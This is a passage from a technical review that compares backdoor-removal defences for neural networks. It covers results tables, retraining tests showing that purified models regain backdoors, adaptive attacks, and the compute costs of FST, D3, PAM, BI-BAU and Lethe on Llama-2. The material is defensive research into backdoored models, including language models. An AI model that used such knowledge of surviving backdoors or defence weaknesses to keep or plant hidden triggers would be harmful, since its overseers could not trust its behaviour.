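Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested several of the same defences with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. They trained the backdoored models for 200 epochs, twice as long as Min and colleagues did, and gave these defences 1% of the training data. Each cell of the table gives the ASR in the 2023 test, then in the 2025 test.

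| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.52 / 1.06 | 5.31 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.49 | 4.77 / 24.43 |
| I-BAU | 1.84 / 76.02 | 43.51 / 8.84 | 1.20 / 0.81 | 42.27 / 5.11 |
| FT-SAM | 2.99 / 2.84 | 40.80 / 1.73 | 1.51 / 1.03 | 19.34 / 1.91 |
| FST | 0.00 / 13.10 | 3.07 / 100 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 13.11 |

Results were consistent only on WaNet. I-BAU went from removing BadNets to mostly failing on it, but improved a great deal on Blended and the label-consistent attack. FT-SAM did far better on Blended and the label-consistent attack than its simplified version had, which supports the suspicion that the 2023 test understated FT-SAM's performance.

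FST had no effect on the Blended backdoor in the later test. A defender could not have seen this from the purified model's clean accuracy, which was 93.40%, the highest of the five fine-tuning methods that Xu, Koffas and colleagues tried on that model. Over all 12 existing attacks in their test, FST left an average ASR of 30.7% and FT-SAM 5.4%, reversing the 2023 ranking of the two methods.

The smaller tuning set is unlikely to explain FST's failure, because Min and colleagues reduced theirs to 50 images and still suppressed the backdoors. The remaining possible explanations are the training of the backdoored model, the exact trigger and FST's settings, such as the penalty strength α and the learning rate. Iwahana and colleagues saw a similar failure with BadNets, where FST left an ASR of 100% and barely changed the accuracy. In both cases, the tuning may have been too weak for the model.

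Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported an attack success rate of 2.13% after FST for the Blended attack at 5% poisoning, close to the 3.07% originally reported in 2023. It is unclear whether they ran the original method, so their result only weakly supports the earlier one.

### D3 at a 10% poisoning rate

Wei and colleagues compared D3 with eight other defences on CIFAR-10, using PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poisoning rate and 5% of the training data as a clean tuning set. One of those defences, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, then trains the model to ignore any that look suspicious. The table gives the average accuracy over five of the attacks tested and the ASR for each attack, in percent.

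| Defence | Accuracy | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Low-frequency | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.98 | 95.03 | 99.92 | 89.73 | 99.28 | 98.26 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.34 | 1.48 | 96.11 | 17.10 | 78.44 | 1.72 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.12 | 57.13 | 99.26 | 1.09 | 98.97 | 0.04 |
| ANP | 91.77 | 4.88 | 84.88 | 2.22 | 39.99 | 1.32 |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.71 | 1.27 | 99.92 | 7.53 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
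| NAD | 92.15 | 2.14 | 97.69 | 22.98 | 47.83 | 1.68 |
| I-BAU | 87.83 | 1.21 | 50.53 | 5.21 | 44.96 | 27.08 |
| FT-SAM | 92.80 | 2.28 | 11.61 | 1.31 | 6.89 | 1.54 |
| SAU | 90.14 | 1.33 | 1.57 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| D3 | 92.34 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.06 |

Most methods cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets and the Input-aware attack to a few percent, so these attacks hardly distinguish the methods. Blended is the hardest attack in the table to remove. Only D3 and SAU brought its ASR below 10%, with FT-SAM just above. Neural Cleanse left the Blended model's accuracy and ASR unchanged, presumably because it found no suspicious trigger to train against.

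SAU and D3 were about equally good at removing backdoors, but D3's accuracy was 2.2 points higher on average. FT-SAM had the highest accuracy and may suit a defender who can accept some remaining risk from faint triggers.

D3 also worked at other poisoning rates. At 1% poisoning, it cut the attack success rate to 0.68% for BadNets, 0.24% for Blended and 1.28% for the low-frequency attack. At 20% poisoning, all three success rates were below 0.8%.

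Wei and colleagues treat FST as a special case of their framework but leave it out of their main comparison, so FST and D3 can only be compared using results from separate papers. At a 10% poisoning rate, FST reduced the attack success rate to 0.01% for BadNets, 0.34% for Blended and 0.14% for WaNet, while D3 reduced it to 0.74%, 0.22% and 0.04%. Both methods lowered accuracy by about one point or less on BadNets and slightly over one point on Blended. These differences are too small, and the backdoored models too different, to favour either method.

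### Why plain fine-tuning failed at 10%

The plain fine-tuning results in the D3 table conflict with one of the main findings of the FST paper. In the FST paper, Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning works when the attacker has poisoned at least 10% of the data, and the attacks they tested included Blended and SSBA. In the D3 paper, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models poisoned with the same two attacks at a 10% rate, and the attack success rate afterward was still 96.11% for Blended and 74.79% for SSBA.

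The learning rate may be the reason. Min and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for full fine-tuning. At low poisoning rates, the higher values removed somewhat more of the Blended backdoor but reduced accuracy. Wei and colleagues used the settings BackdoorBench recommends and did not search for stronger ones. A shortage of clean data cannot be the reason, since Wei and colleagues had more than twice as much as Min and colleagues.

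Their fine-tuning may have been too gentle. It reduced accuracy by only 0.69 points on the Blended model and 0.74 on the SSBA model, compared with an average of about two points in Min and colleagues' tests at low poisoning rates, though the larger tuning set would also have protected accuracy. In the experiment that led to D3, moving the weights further in the direction of fine-tuning weakened the SSBA backdoor. A higher learning rate or longer training might have had the same effect.

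The backdoored models also differed. Min and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models from scratch, while Wei and colleagues downloaded PreAct-ResNet18 models from BackdoorBench where they could. Before any defence, Wei and colleagues' Blended model was 0.89 points less accurate than its counterpart in the FST paper, and their SSBA model was 1.46 points less accurate, so either the architecture or the training recipe noticeably affected accuracy.

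Gentle tuning probably doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because studies also disagree about the label-consistent attack. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes it at a 5% poisoning rate. At the same rate, Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that fine-tuning left an ASR of 88.52%, even though the tuning was strong enough to lower accuracy by four points.

Fine-tuning both sets of 10% models at the same three learning rates would be a fairly easy way to settle the conflict. Linear probing on the BackdoorBench models would also help, since retraining only the head gave Min and colleagues their best results at high poisoning rates. Until then, the 10% threshold is best read as a finding about one set of models. Even within the D3 paper, which used a single poisoning rate, fine-tuning left attack success rates ranging from 1.48% to 96.11% depending on the attack.

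### Attackers who adapt

Min and colleagues tested FST against adaptive attacks that suppress the separation between triggered and clean features, and it withstood nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FST cut the success rate of Qi and colleagues' blended attack to 1.37%, compared with 3.85% for ANP, 15.49% for I-BAU, 28.52% for NGF and 42.25% for the simplified FT-SAM. FST also cut the rate to between 0.6% and 1.5% on GTSRB and with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The exception was VGG19-BN, where the rate was 45.44% with FST and 14.57% with the simplified FT-SAM.

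Xu, Koffas and colleagues confirmed the result on ResNet-18. FST reduced the same attack's success rate to 1.19% at 5% poisoning, although it had left ordinary Blended at 100%. This result also counts against the entanglement hypothesis.

Qi and colleagues designed their attack to evade filters that search the training data for a poisoned cluster. FST does not depend on finding such a cluster, so Min and colleagues' claim that an attack which suppresses separation is also a strong adaptive attack on FST is doubtful. Nobody in these tests tried to defeat FST's own penalty, so the results show that FST can handle a difficult class of attacks, but not that it would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

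Wei and colleagues tested their own defence, D3, against an attacker who knows that it moves the weights. The attacker therefore uses sharpness-aware training to plant the backdoor in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights have little effect. A larger perturbation budget is meant to give a flatter minimum. The table gives the remaining ASR in percent at the smallest and largest budgets they tried.

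| Attack | Budget | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0 | 96.43 | 26.30 | 17.74 | 0.76 |
| BadNets | 3.0 | 95.60 | 71.24 | 54.79 | 1.24 |
| Blended | 1.0 | 99.73 | 71.80 | 72.71 | 0.14 |
| Blended | 3.0 | 99.78 | 82.17 | 91.93 | 2.74 |
| WaNet | 1.0 | 91.52 | 15.88 | 5.57 | 0.84 |
| WaNet | 3.0 | 96.13 | 21.38 | 18.87 | 1.48 |

The flat minimum made FT-SAM much less effective, as one would expect of a method that seeks flatter weights. In the main comparison, FT-SAM had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for Blended to 11.61%. D3 kept ASR below 3% throughout, with accuracy between 90.89% and 91.81%. For all three attacks, its ASR was slightly higher at the largest budget than at the smallest.

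This is good evidence that D3 does not rely on the backdoor sitting in a sharp minimum, but it covers only one strategy, which the defence's designers chose themselves.

Newer attacks have been harder for FST to remove. After FST, the attack that Xu, Koffas and colleagues introduced in January 2025 still had an ASR of 92.71% to 99.92% on CIFAR-10. The attack that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026 still had an ASR of 60.18% to 87.80% on CIFAR-10 and 40.15% to 71.29% on GTSRB.

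Both results are imperfect tests of FST. Xu, Koffas and colleagues' version also failed completely against the ordinary Blended attack, so some of the new attack's success may come from how they set up the defence. Wang and colleagues do not say whose code they ran, and their two descriptions of FST both differ from the original. But their version did cut the success rates of most older attacks to a few percent or less. Neither group tested D3.

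### How far the comparisons generalise

Conflicting results are common in the field. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and ran over 3,000 experiments, testing representative defences against five attacks on four architectures, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Effectiveness varied substantially with the setup, and several defences did considerably worse on harder datasets and against less visible triggers than their designers had reported.

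The review by Abad and colleagues also shows that defences are usually tested under a narrow range of conditions. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and larger images. Tests against an attacker who knows the defence were very rare. Abad and colleagues also criticise bias in the choice of settings. The FST comparison shows this bias towards both methods, since ANP got a favourable cut-off and FST got a redesigned penalty for VGG19-BN.

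The FST and D3 papers have more thorough evaluations than most. Both cover several architectures and at least three datasets, and both include some form of adaptive attack. The FST paper also tests pre-trained Swin Transformers, where just replacing the head worked nearly as well as FST. But the most detailed comparisons in both papers are on CIFAR-10, and neither includes ImageNet-1K.

FT-SAM's effectiveness can depend heavily on the dataset and network. In tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of AdvDoor, an older attack, from 100% to 1.23% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a more recent architecture, AdvDoor still succeeded 98.90% of the time after FT-SAM, although the success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet fell below 3%. Testing only those three attacks, which are the most familiar, would not have revealed the difference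 between the two settings.

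## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer changes the network's answers, but the trigger may still affect the network's internal features. A defence removes the backdoor if it eliminates that effect, and only suppresses the backdoor if the effect remains but no longer leads to the target class.

In the toy street-sign network, changing the extractor to ignore the sticker removes the backdoor, while lowering the sticker's weight in the head from 4 to 0 only suppresses it. Both repaired networks give a stickered stop sign 3 points for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", the same as a clean stop sign, so these scores don't show which repair was made.

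Further training distinguishes the two networks. Suppose each network trains on a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit". In the first network, the sign's features are still (3, 1, 1) and "speed limit" has a probability of 0.12. The gradient for the sticker's weight is (0.12 − 1) × 1 = −0.88, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the weight from 0 to 0.88. Clean images do not push it back down. In the second network, the stickered sign has the same features as a clean stop sign, (3, 1, 0), so no head can classify them differently. The extractor would have to learn to detect the sticker again.

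Post-purification robustness is how well a purified model resists regaining the backdoor when someone trains it further. Checking the purified model's outputs is not enough to establish it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the group that designed FT-SAM) defines "complete backdoor unlearning" as giving the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images. Both toy networks would meet that definition, although only one would resist retraining.

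### Retraining purified models

In 2024, Min and colleagues trained purified models for five more epochs on a small set of images. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They did the same with a clean model, trained without poison, and with models from exact purification. Exact purification, which is a control and not a usable defence, fine-tunes the backdoored model on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger.

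The table gives the ASR before and after retraining, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
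| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |

After retraining, the average ASR over all the networks and datasets in the main test returned to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. Measuring clean accuracy would not have revealed this. For example, the FST model with the BadNets backdoor scored 93.89% before retraining and 93.92% after it.

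A few purified models still had a low ASR after retraining. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR of ANP's Blended model rose only from 0.29% to 0.82%, and on ResNet-50 the ASR of I-BAU's BadNets model reached only 17.94%. Every FST model ended higher, with the lowest ASR at 56.07% for the label-consistent attack on ResNet-50.

Min and colleagues also restored the backdoor behaviour without changing the purified models' weights. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports the same weakness, to varying degrees, in FT-SAM, SAU and a newer pruning method.

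The most important control is the clean model, which was trained on the same triggered images for the same number of epochs and mostly failed to learn the backdoor. The purified models must therefore have kept something from their poisoned training. Exact purification rules out the possibility that tuning alone makes a model easy to backdoor.

But the size of the contrast between purified and clean models depends on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues kept this number very small because a few more, such as ten for BadNets, would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR too. The test therefore measures how much faster a purified model relearns the backdoor than a clean model learns it. Plotting the ASR against the number of triggered images for both models would be more informative.

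Exact purification may not remove the backdoor either. It trains the model to label triggered images correctly, and the model could learn to do this by counteracting the trigger's features while still computing them. The low attack success rate after retraining shows strong resistance, but well-trained suppression could produce that resistance.

### The line back to the backdoored model

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined the models that lie on a straight line between the backdoored weights W_0 and the purified weights W_1,

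W(t) = (1 − t)W_0 + tW_1, for t from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly mode-connected if there is no error barrier along the straight line between their weights. Min and colleagues measured the backdoor error, which is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR), on triggered test images.

With exact purification, the ASR stayed low as t decreased from 1 and rose only below t = 0.2, where the backdoored model makes up more than 80% of the mixture. With ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, the ASR tended to pass 20% once t fell below 0.5. The error on clean images barely rose at any value of t. Min and colleagues conclude that the ordinary defences leave the purified model too close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining brings the backdoor back.

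Backdoor error must rise somewhere along the line between the backdoored and purified models, because only one of them has the backdoor. That rise isn't enough to support the conclusion they also draw, that the two models lie in separate basins of the loss. A barrier between basins would be a stretch in the middle where the error is higher than at both ends.

The curves don't measure distance either, because t is only a fraction of the way from the backdoored model to the purified one. If a purified model lies 10 units from the backdoored one and its backdoor returns at t = 0.5, retraining has to undo 5 units. If another purified model lies 4 units away and its backdoor returns at t = 0.2, retraining has to undo only 3.2 units, even though its curve looks safer.

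Min and colleagues drew further lines from the exactly purified model to the models from other defences. The backdoor error stayed high along each line, so by this measure all the purified models lie in one connected region. Yet some of them regained the backdoor almost completely, while one did not.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues turned the idea into a defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which trains the network to classify correctly even after its weights have moved a short way back toward the backdoored model:

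1. Use BTI-DBF's trigger inversion to make images with an estimated trigger. Give them their correct labels and add them to the clean tuning set.
2. Start with the current weights W equal to the backdoored weights W_0.
3. Compute W_d = W_0 − W, the direction from the current weights to the backdoored ones.
4. Step a distance ρ in that direction, to W̃ = W + ρ·W_d/‖W_d‖.
5. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at W̃ on a batch of tuning images.
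6. Apply it to the current weights, W ← W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.
7. Return to step 3.

(In the first round W_d is zero and has no direction, so an implementation needs some fix, such as starting with one ordinary step.)

Suppose tuning has lowered the sticker's weight in the toy network from 4 to 0, and the estimated trigger matches the sticker. On a stickered stop sign with the correct label, the gradient for that weight is 0.12. With ρ = 0.5, PAM instead computes the gradient at a weight of 0.5, where it is 0.18. This makes the update about 50% larger, so it pushes the weight further below zero.

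FT-SAM also computes its gradient at displaced weights, but it displaces them in the direction that raises the loss most. When Min and colleagues combined sharpness-aware tuning with BTI-DBF's images, retraining brought the ASR back to between 92.01% and 100%. The direction of the displacement therefore seems to matter, although the combination was also weaker before retraining, when its ASR for Blended was already 42.49%.

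The next table gives PAM's averages in percent at a 5% poisoning rate. The last column shows exact purification for comparison.

| Network and data | Accuracy before PAM | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Exact purification, ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.14 | 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 |
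| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.60 | 87.76 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.83 | 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 73.10 | 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 |

This is a large improvement on the earlier defences, though smaller than the paper's text suggests. The average ASR after retraining was 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR for SSBA returned to 14.26%, although the text puts the average below 4.5% on all three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 3.27 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.87 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with the loss of about 2 points given in the text, and FST lost even more on both.

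On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A defender doesn't know the attack and could not choose this way, but could follow the rule suggested for FST's α and keep clean accuracy above a preset threshold. For Blended, a threshold of 92% would have worked:

| ρ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR after PAM (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
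|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Between ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the ASR before retraining hardly changed, but the ASR after it fell by almost three quarters.

### Later tests

PAM did much worse in the 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues, who used ten attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table gives the averages in percent.

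| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| True trigger, correct labels | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |

Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's failures on BTI-DBF, which estimates the trigger poorly when its features overlap with clean ones. This explanation is plausible for clean-label attacks such as SIG, where PAM's ASR returned to 69.62%, but less convincing for BadNets, where it returned to 58.10%. In Min and colleagues' own BadNets test at the same 10% poisoning rate, it was 1.47%.

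The two tests' results for ANP differ in the opposite direction. Its BadNets model regained an ASR of 100% in the 2024 test but only 3.60% in the 2026 test. ANP had lowered that model's accuracy by less than half a point in the earlier test and by 3.75 points in the later one, so heavier pruning may have damaged the backdoor more permanently.

Even tuning with the true trigger did not always have a lasting effect. Against Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, the attack success rate rose from 2.60% to 70.80% after retraining. The results table includes no clean model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the model learning the backdoor from scratch during retraining.

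Zhu and colleagues' own method, BI-BAU, trains on perturbed images, as SAU does. It looks for changes to an image that mislead the backdoored model but not the current one, and that shift the features along the difference between the two models' heads. It then trains the current model to give these images their true labels. Extra terms in the training objective limit changes to the weights that clean images depend on, and push the weights that the perturbed images depend on away from their values in the backdoored model.

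When BI-BAU was run without the terms aimed at the backdoor, retraining raised the average attack success rate over four attacks from 10.15% to 74.62%. With those terms, the rate rose from 1.60% to 5.50%. BI-BAU also resisted two attacks designed to entangle the trigger with clean features, but the accuracy of those models fell from about 92% to 75%.

The effect also appears in language models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a defence for adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a language model to a task. A purified adapter with an ASR of 0% returned to 100% after one epoch of training on five poisoned examples. The original model and a harmlessly trained adapter stayed at 0%.

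For vision-language models, Yang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 500. Models defended by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50, while the ASR of models treated with OrthoPurify rose substantially more slowly. The comparison did not include a clean model, so a model treated with OrthoPurify may still relearn the backdoor faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

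### Surviving features or nearby weights

Min and colleagues attribute fast relearning to backdoor features that survive in the purified model. Their retraining test does not measure those features. Zhu and colleagues measured them with a coefficient that compares backdoor-related activations in the purified and backdoored models, and is higher when more of the backdoor remains. ANP scored higher than SAU on all seven attacks they measured, but after retraining, its ASR was lower than SAU's on six of them. Either the coefficient misses the activations that matter, or something other than surviving features controls how fast a model relearns.

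One possible explanation is that a purified model may lie close to weights with a working backdoor, so that a few training steps are enough to reach them. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found some support for this in a related problem. They made image classifiers forget 500 unusual training images from CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy on those images to around 50%. For several unlearning methods, further training on only the other training images returned accuracy on the 500 images to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the 500 images stayed at about 50%.

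This control is cleaner than the one for backdoors, because the retraining set contained none of the forgotten images. The methods that moved the weights furthest were generally the most resistant, and this distance was a better predictor of resistance than the error along the connecting line. One of the most resistant methods maximised distance over the whole network. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

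Still, distance from the backdoored weights cannot by itself explain how quickly a purified model regains the backdoor. Reordering the model's units can move its weights much further away, yet under plain gradient descent the reordered copy would regain the backdoor exactly as fast as the original purified model.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments on language models. They measured whether each method mainly changed the weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the text to be kept. Over 24 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the amount relearned, compared with −0.10 for total distance, where −1 is a perfect prediction. BI-BAU's ablation fits this result, since its distance term also favours particular weights.

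The two explanations overlap in practice, because a defence that leaves most of the feature extractor unchanged keeps both the trigger's features and the nearby weights that use them.

### Methods that move the head away

FST is the clearest case because its penalty acts only on the head and its models regained the backdoor in every setting. If the extractor still responds to the trigger, a few triggered images are enough to retrain the head to use that response.

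FST's aim may make this worse. It is designed to separate the features of triggered images from those of clean images of the target class, but a separate cluster also makes the trigger easy for a new head to detect. If a defence had fully removed the trigger's effect, the features of a stickered stop sign would lie among those of clean stop signs.

D3 may or may not remove the backdoor. Its main version rewards distance only in the linear layers, which suggests it may share FST's weakness, but the t-SNE plot by Wei and colleagues looks more like removal. Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues retrained a model purified with D3. Since D3 also works on earlier layers, retraining models purified at different depths would show whether shifting the extractor's weights gives more lasting protection than shifting the head's.

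## Computing time and data needed by each method

Purification costs a defender gradient computations, machine time, clean examples and a search for good settings. The search is the easiest cost to overlook.

### Work on each batch

A gradient evaluation here means one forward and one backward pass for one image. The forward pass computes the class scores, and the backward pass computes how the loss changes with each weight. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so a forward pass alone counts as a third of a gradient evaluation.

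| Method | Gradient evaluations per image in a batch | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | none |
| FST | 1 | penalty on the head, rescaling |
| D3 | 1 | distance over the linear layers, rescaling |
| FT-SAM | 2 | none |
| NGF | about ⅓ | Fisher matrix for the head |
| NAD | about 1⅓ | fine-tuning the teacher first |
| ANP | 3 with one inner step | choosing the mask cut-off |
| I-BAU | 1 per inner step, 1 for the update, more for the correction | none |
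| SAU | about 12 | a frozen copy of the model |
| Quadratic programme | about 1 | one small programme per class |
| PAM | 1 | trigger inversion first |

The penalty in FST adds almost no computing time. Its gradient, α·w_ori, has 5,120 entries for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and FST adds it once per batch, while a forward pass uses each of the network's 11 million weights at least once per image. D3's distance term adds similarly little computing time. D3 could skip the backward pass through the network whenever the clean loss is below ε, because its penalty on that loss then has no gradient.

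FT-SAM needs two gradients per update, one to find the worst nearby weights and one to compute the update. PAM also computes its gradient at displaced weights, but it needs only one because it finds the direction back to the original weights by subtraction.

The adversarial methods need the most computation per batch. SAU takes five steps to find a perturbation, each with a gradient through two models, and then trains on both the clean and the perturbed image. I-BAU adds an iterative solver for its corrected gradient. Min and colleagues ran that solver for five iterations, each of which differentiates through another gradient. The inner steps of ANP, I-BAU and SAU don't need gradients for the network's weights, and omitting them cuts the computation in these steps by about a third, so the counts in the table are somewhat high.

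The quadratic programme saves computing time by calculating both of its loss terms from the same features. Each image goes through the extractor once, and only the small head runs twice.

Methods that reconstruct a trigger must search for it before they can repair the network. If the search runs once per class, with the same number of steps each time, Tiny-ImageNet needs 20 times as many steps as CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF searches only once but has to train a mask and a generator network.

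### A worked count for CIFAR-10

In the 2023 tests, the clean tuning set was 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 1,000 images. FST ran for 10 epochs, or 10,000 per-image gradient evaluations. With batches of 128 images, that is only 80 weight updates.

Min and colleagues gave their simplified FT-SAM 100 epochs. With two gradients per step, it needed

1,000 × 100 × 2 = 200,000

gradient evaluations, 20 times as many as FST. FE-tuning and FT-init also ran for 100 epochs but with one gradient per step, so they needed 100,000. ANP's usual 2,000 batches, at 128 images each and three gradients per image, come to 768,000.

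All of these methods need much less computation than training the model. Min and colleagues trained the backdoored ResNet-18 on the other 49,000 images for 100 epochs, or 4.9 million gradient evaluations. FST needs about 0.2% of that number, the simplified FT-SAM about 4% and ANP about 16%.

Most of the gap between FST and FT-SAM comes from FT-SAM's longer schedule, which accounts for a factor of ten, while its extra gradient accounts for a factor of two. Min and colleagues used a pre-trained Swin Transformer on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and tuned it for 15 epochs with FST and 20 with the other tuning methods. With these schedules, the simplified FT-SAM needed only 2.7 times as many gradient evaluations as FST, and FT-init needed 1.3 times as many.

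FST also saves less computing time relative to training on these datasets. The tuning set was 5% of the data, and planting the backdoor took only 10 epochs on the other 95%. FST therefore used about 8% as much computing time as planting the backdoor, not counting the original pre-training.

The longer schedules had some justification. Min and colleagues plotted the ASR against the number of epochs for FST and four other tuning methods, using four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. FST brought the ASR below 5% in far fewer epochs than the others. Stopping the other methods after 10 epochs would have saved time but left more of the backdoor in place.

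For some methods, though, 100 epochs was probably too many. On GTSRB, the ASR of FE-tuning and FT-init rose as tuning went on, so a shorter run would have taken less computing time and been more effective. However, a defender has no plot of ASR by epoch and has to choose the number of epochs in advance.

### Measured times

Wei and colleagues timed D3 and other defences on a server with an RTX 3090 graphics card and a 32-core AMD EPYC 7543 processor. They ran every method for the same number of epochs and divided its time by that of plain fine-tuning. D3 took slightly longer than fine-tuning and was faster than most of the other defences.

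This is a fair comparison of computing time per epoch, and it agrees with the count of gradients. It doesn't show how long each method takes to remove a backdoor, because it ignores how many epochs each method needs. Min and colleagues' comparison mixes the time each step takes with the effect of their chosen schedule. A more useful test would report the time each method takes to reach a given ASR, using settings that a defender could have chosen.

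Some recent methods for larger models save time by doing very little training. OrthoPurify, for example, purified a vision-language model in 46 seconds of GPU time.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, report a similar saving for language models. Their method, Lethe, leaves the backdoored model untrained and dilutes it with a clean one:

1. Take the public pre-trained model from before the attacker's training and fine-tune it on a small clean set.
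2. Merge its weights with those of the backdoored model.
3. When the merged model is in use, add dictionary definitions of a query's keywords to the query.

The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of a d × r and an r × k matrix, with r much smaller than d and k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

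The merge needs no gradients. By default, Lethe uses spherical interpolation,

θ_merge = [ sin((1 − t)ω)·θ_bd + sin(tω)·θ_clean ] / sin ω,

where θ_bd and θ_clean are the two sets of weights, ω is the angle between them and t sets the share of the clean model. With ω = 60° and t = 0.5, each model's weights are multiplied by 0.58 and then added.

The table gives the training time in minutes and the remaining ASR for Llama-2, an older model with 7 billion parameters. Among the attacks, CBA spreads several trigger words over the prompt, BadEdit plants its trigger by directly editing a few weights, and DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns of a chat. BEEAR is an adversarial removal method that works on the model's internal embeddings.

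| Defence | CBA, time | CBA, ASR (%) | BadEdit, time | BadEdit, ASR (%) | DTBA, time | DTBA, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – | 100 | – | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 227 | 100 | 218 | 8.7 | 153 | 18.5 |
| NAD | 174 | 17.1 | 178 | 37.9 | 160 | 14.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 38 | 14.0 | 29 | 38.1 | 27 | 3.5 |
| BEEAR | 30 | 83.4 | 32 | 3.7 | 21 | 8.5 |
| Lethe | 34 | 3.1 | 32 | 5.2 | 19 | 8.0 |

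Chen and colleagues timed the methods on five attacks. Lethe took 19 to 34 minutes, while fine-tuning and NAD took 153 to 227 minutes. Fine-pruning and BEEAR were about as fast as Lethe, and each beat it on one attack in the table. Lethe's advantage over these two is that it never failed badly, which matters more to a defender than saving a few minutes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the time saved to LoRA, the small tuning set and the fast merge. The small tuning set probably matters most. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights but still needs a full forward pass and most of the backward pass, so it should save only about a third of the computation. Its lower memory use can speed up training further. Fine-pruning, which also tuned on 10% of the data, took about as long as Lethe.

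Lethe adds definitions to each query, which slightly increases the running time. The chat tests took 41 to 48 minutes with Lethe and 40 to 47 minutes with an ordinary fine-tuned model.

### Clean examples

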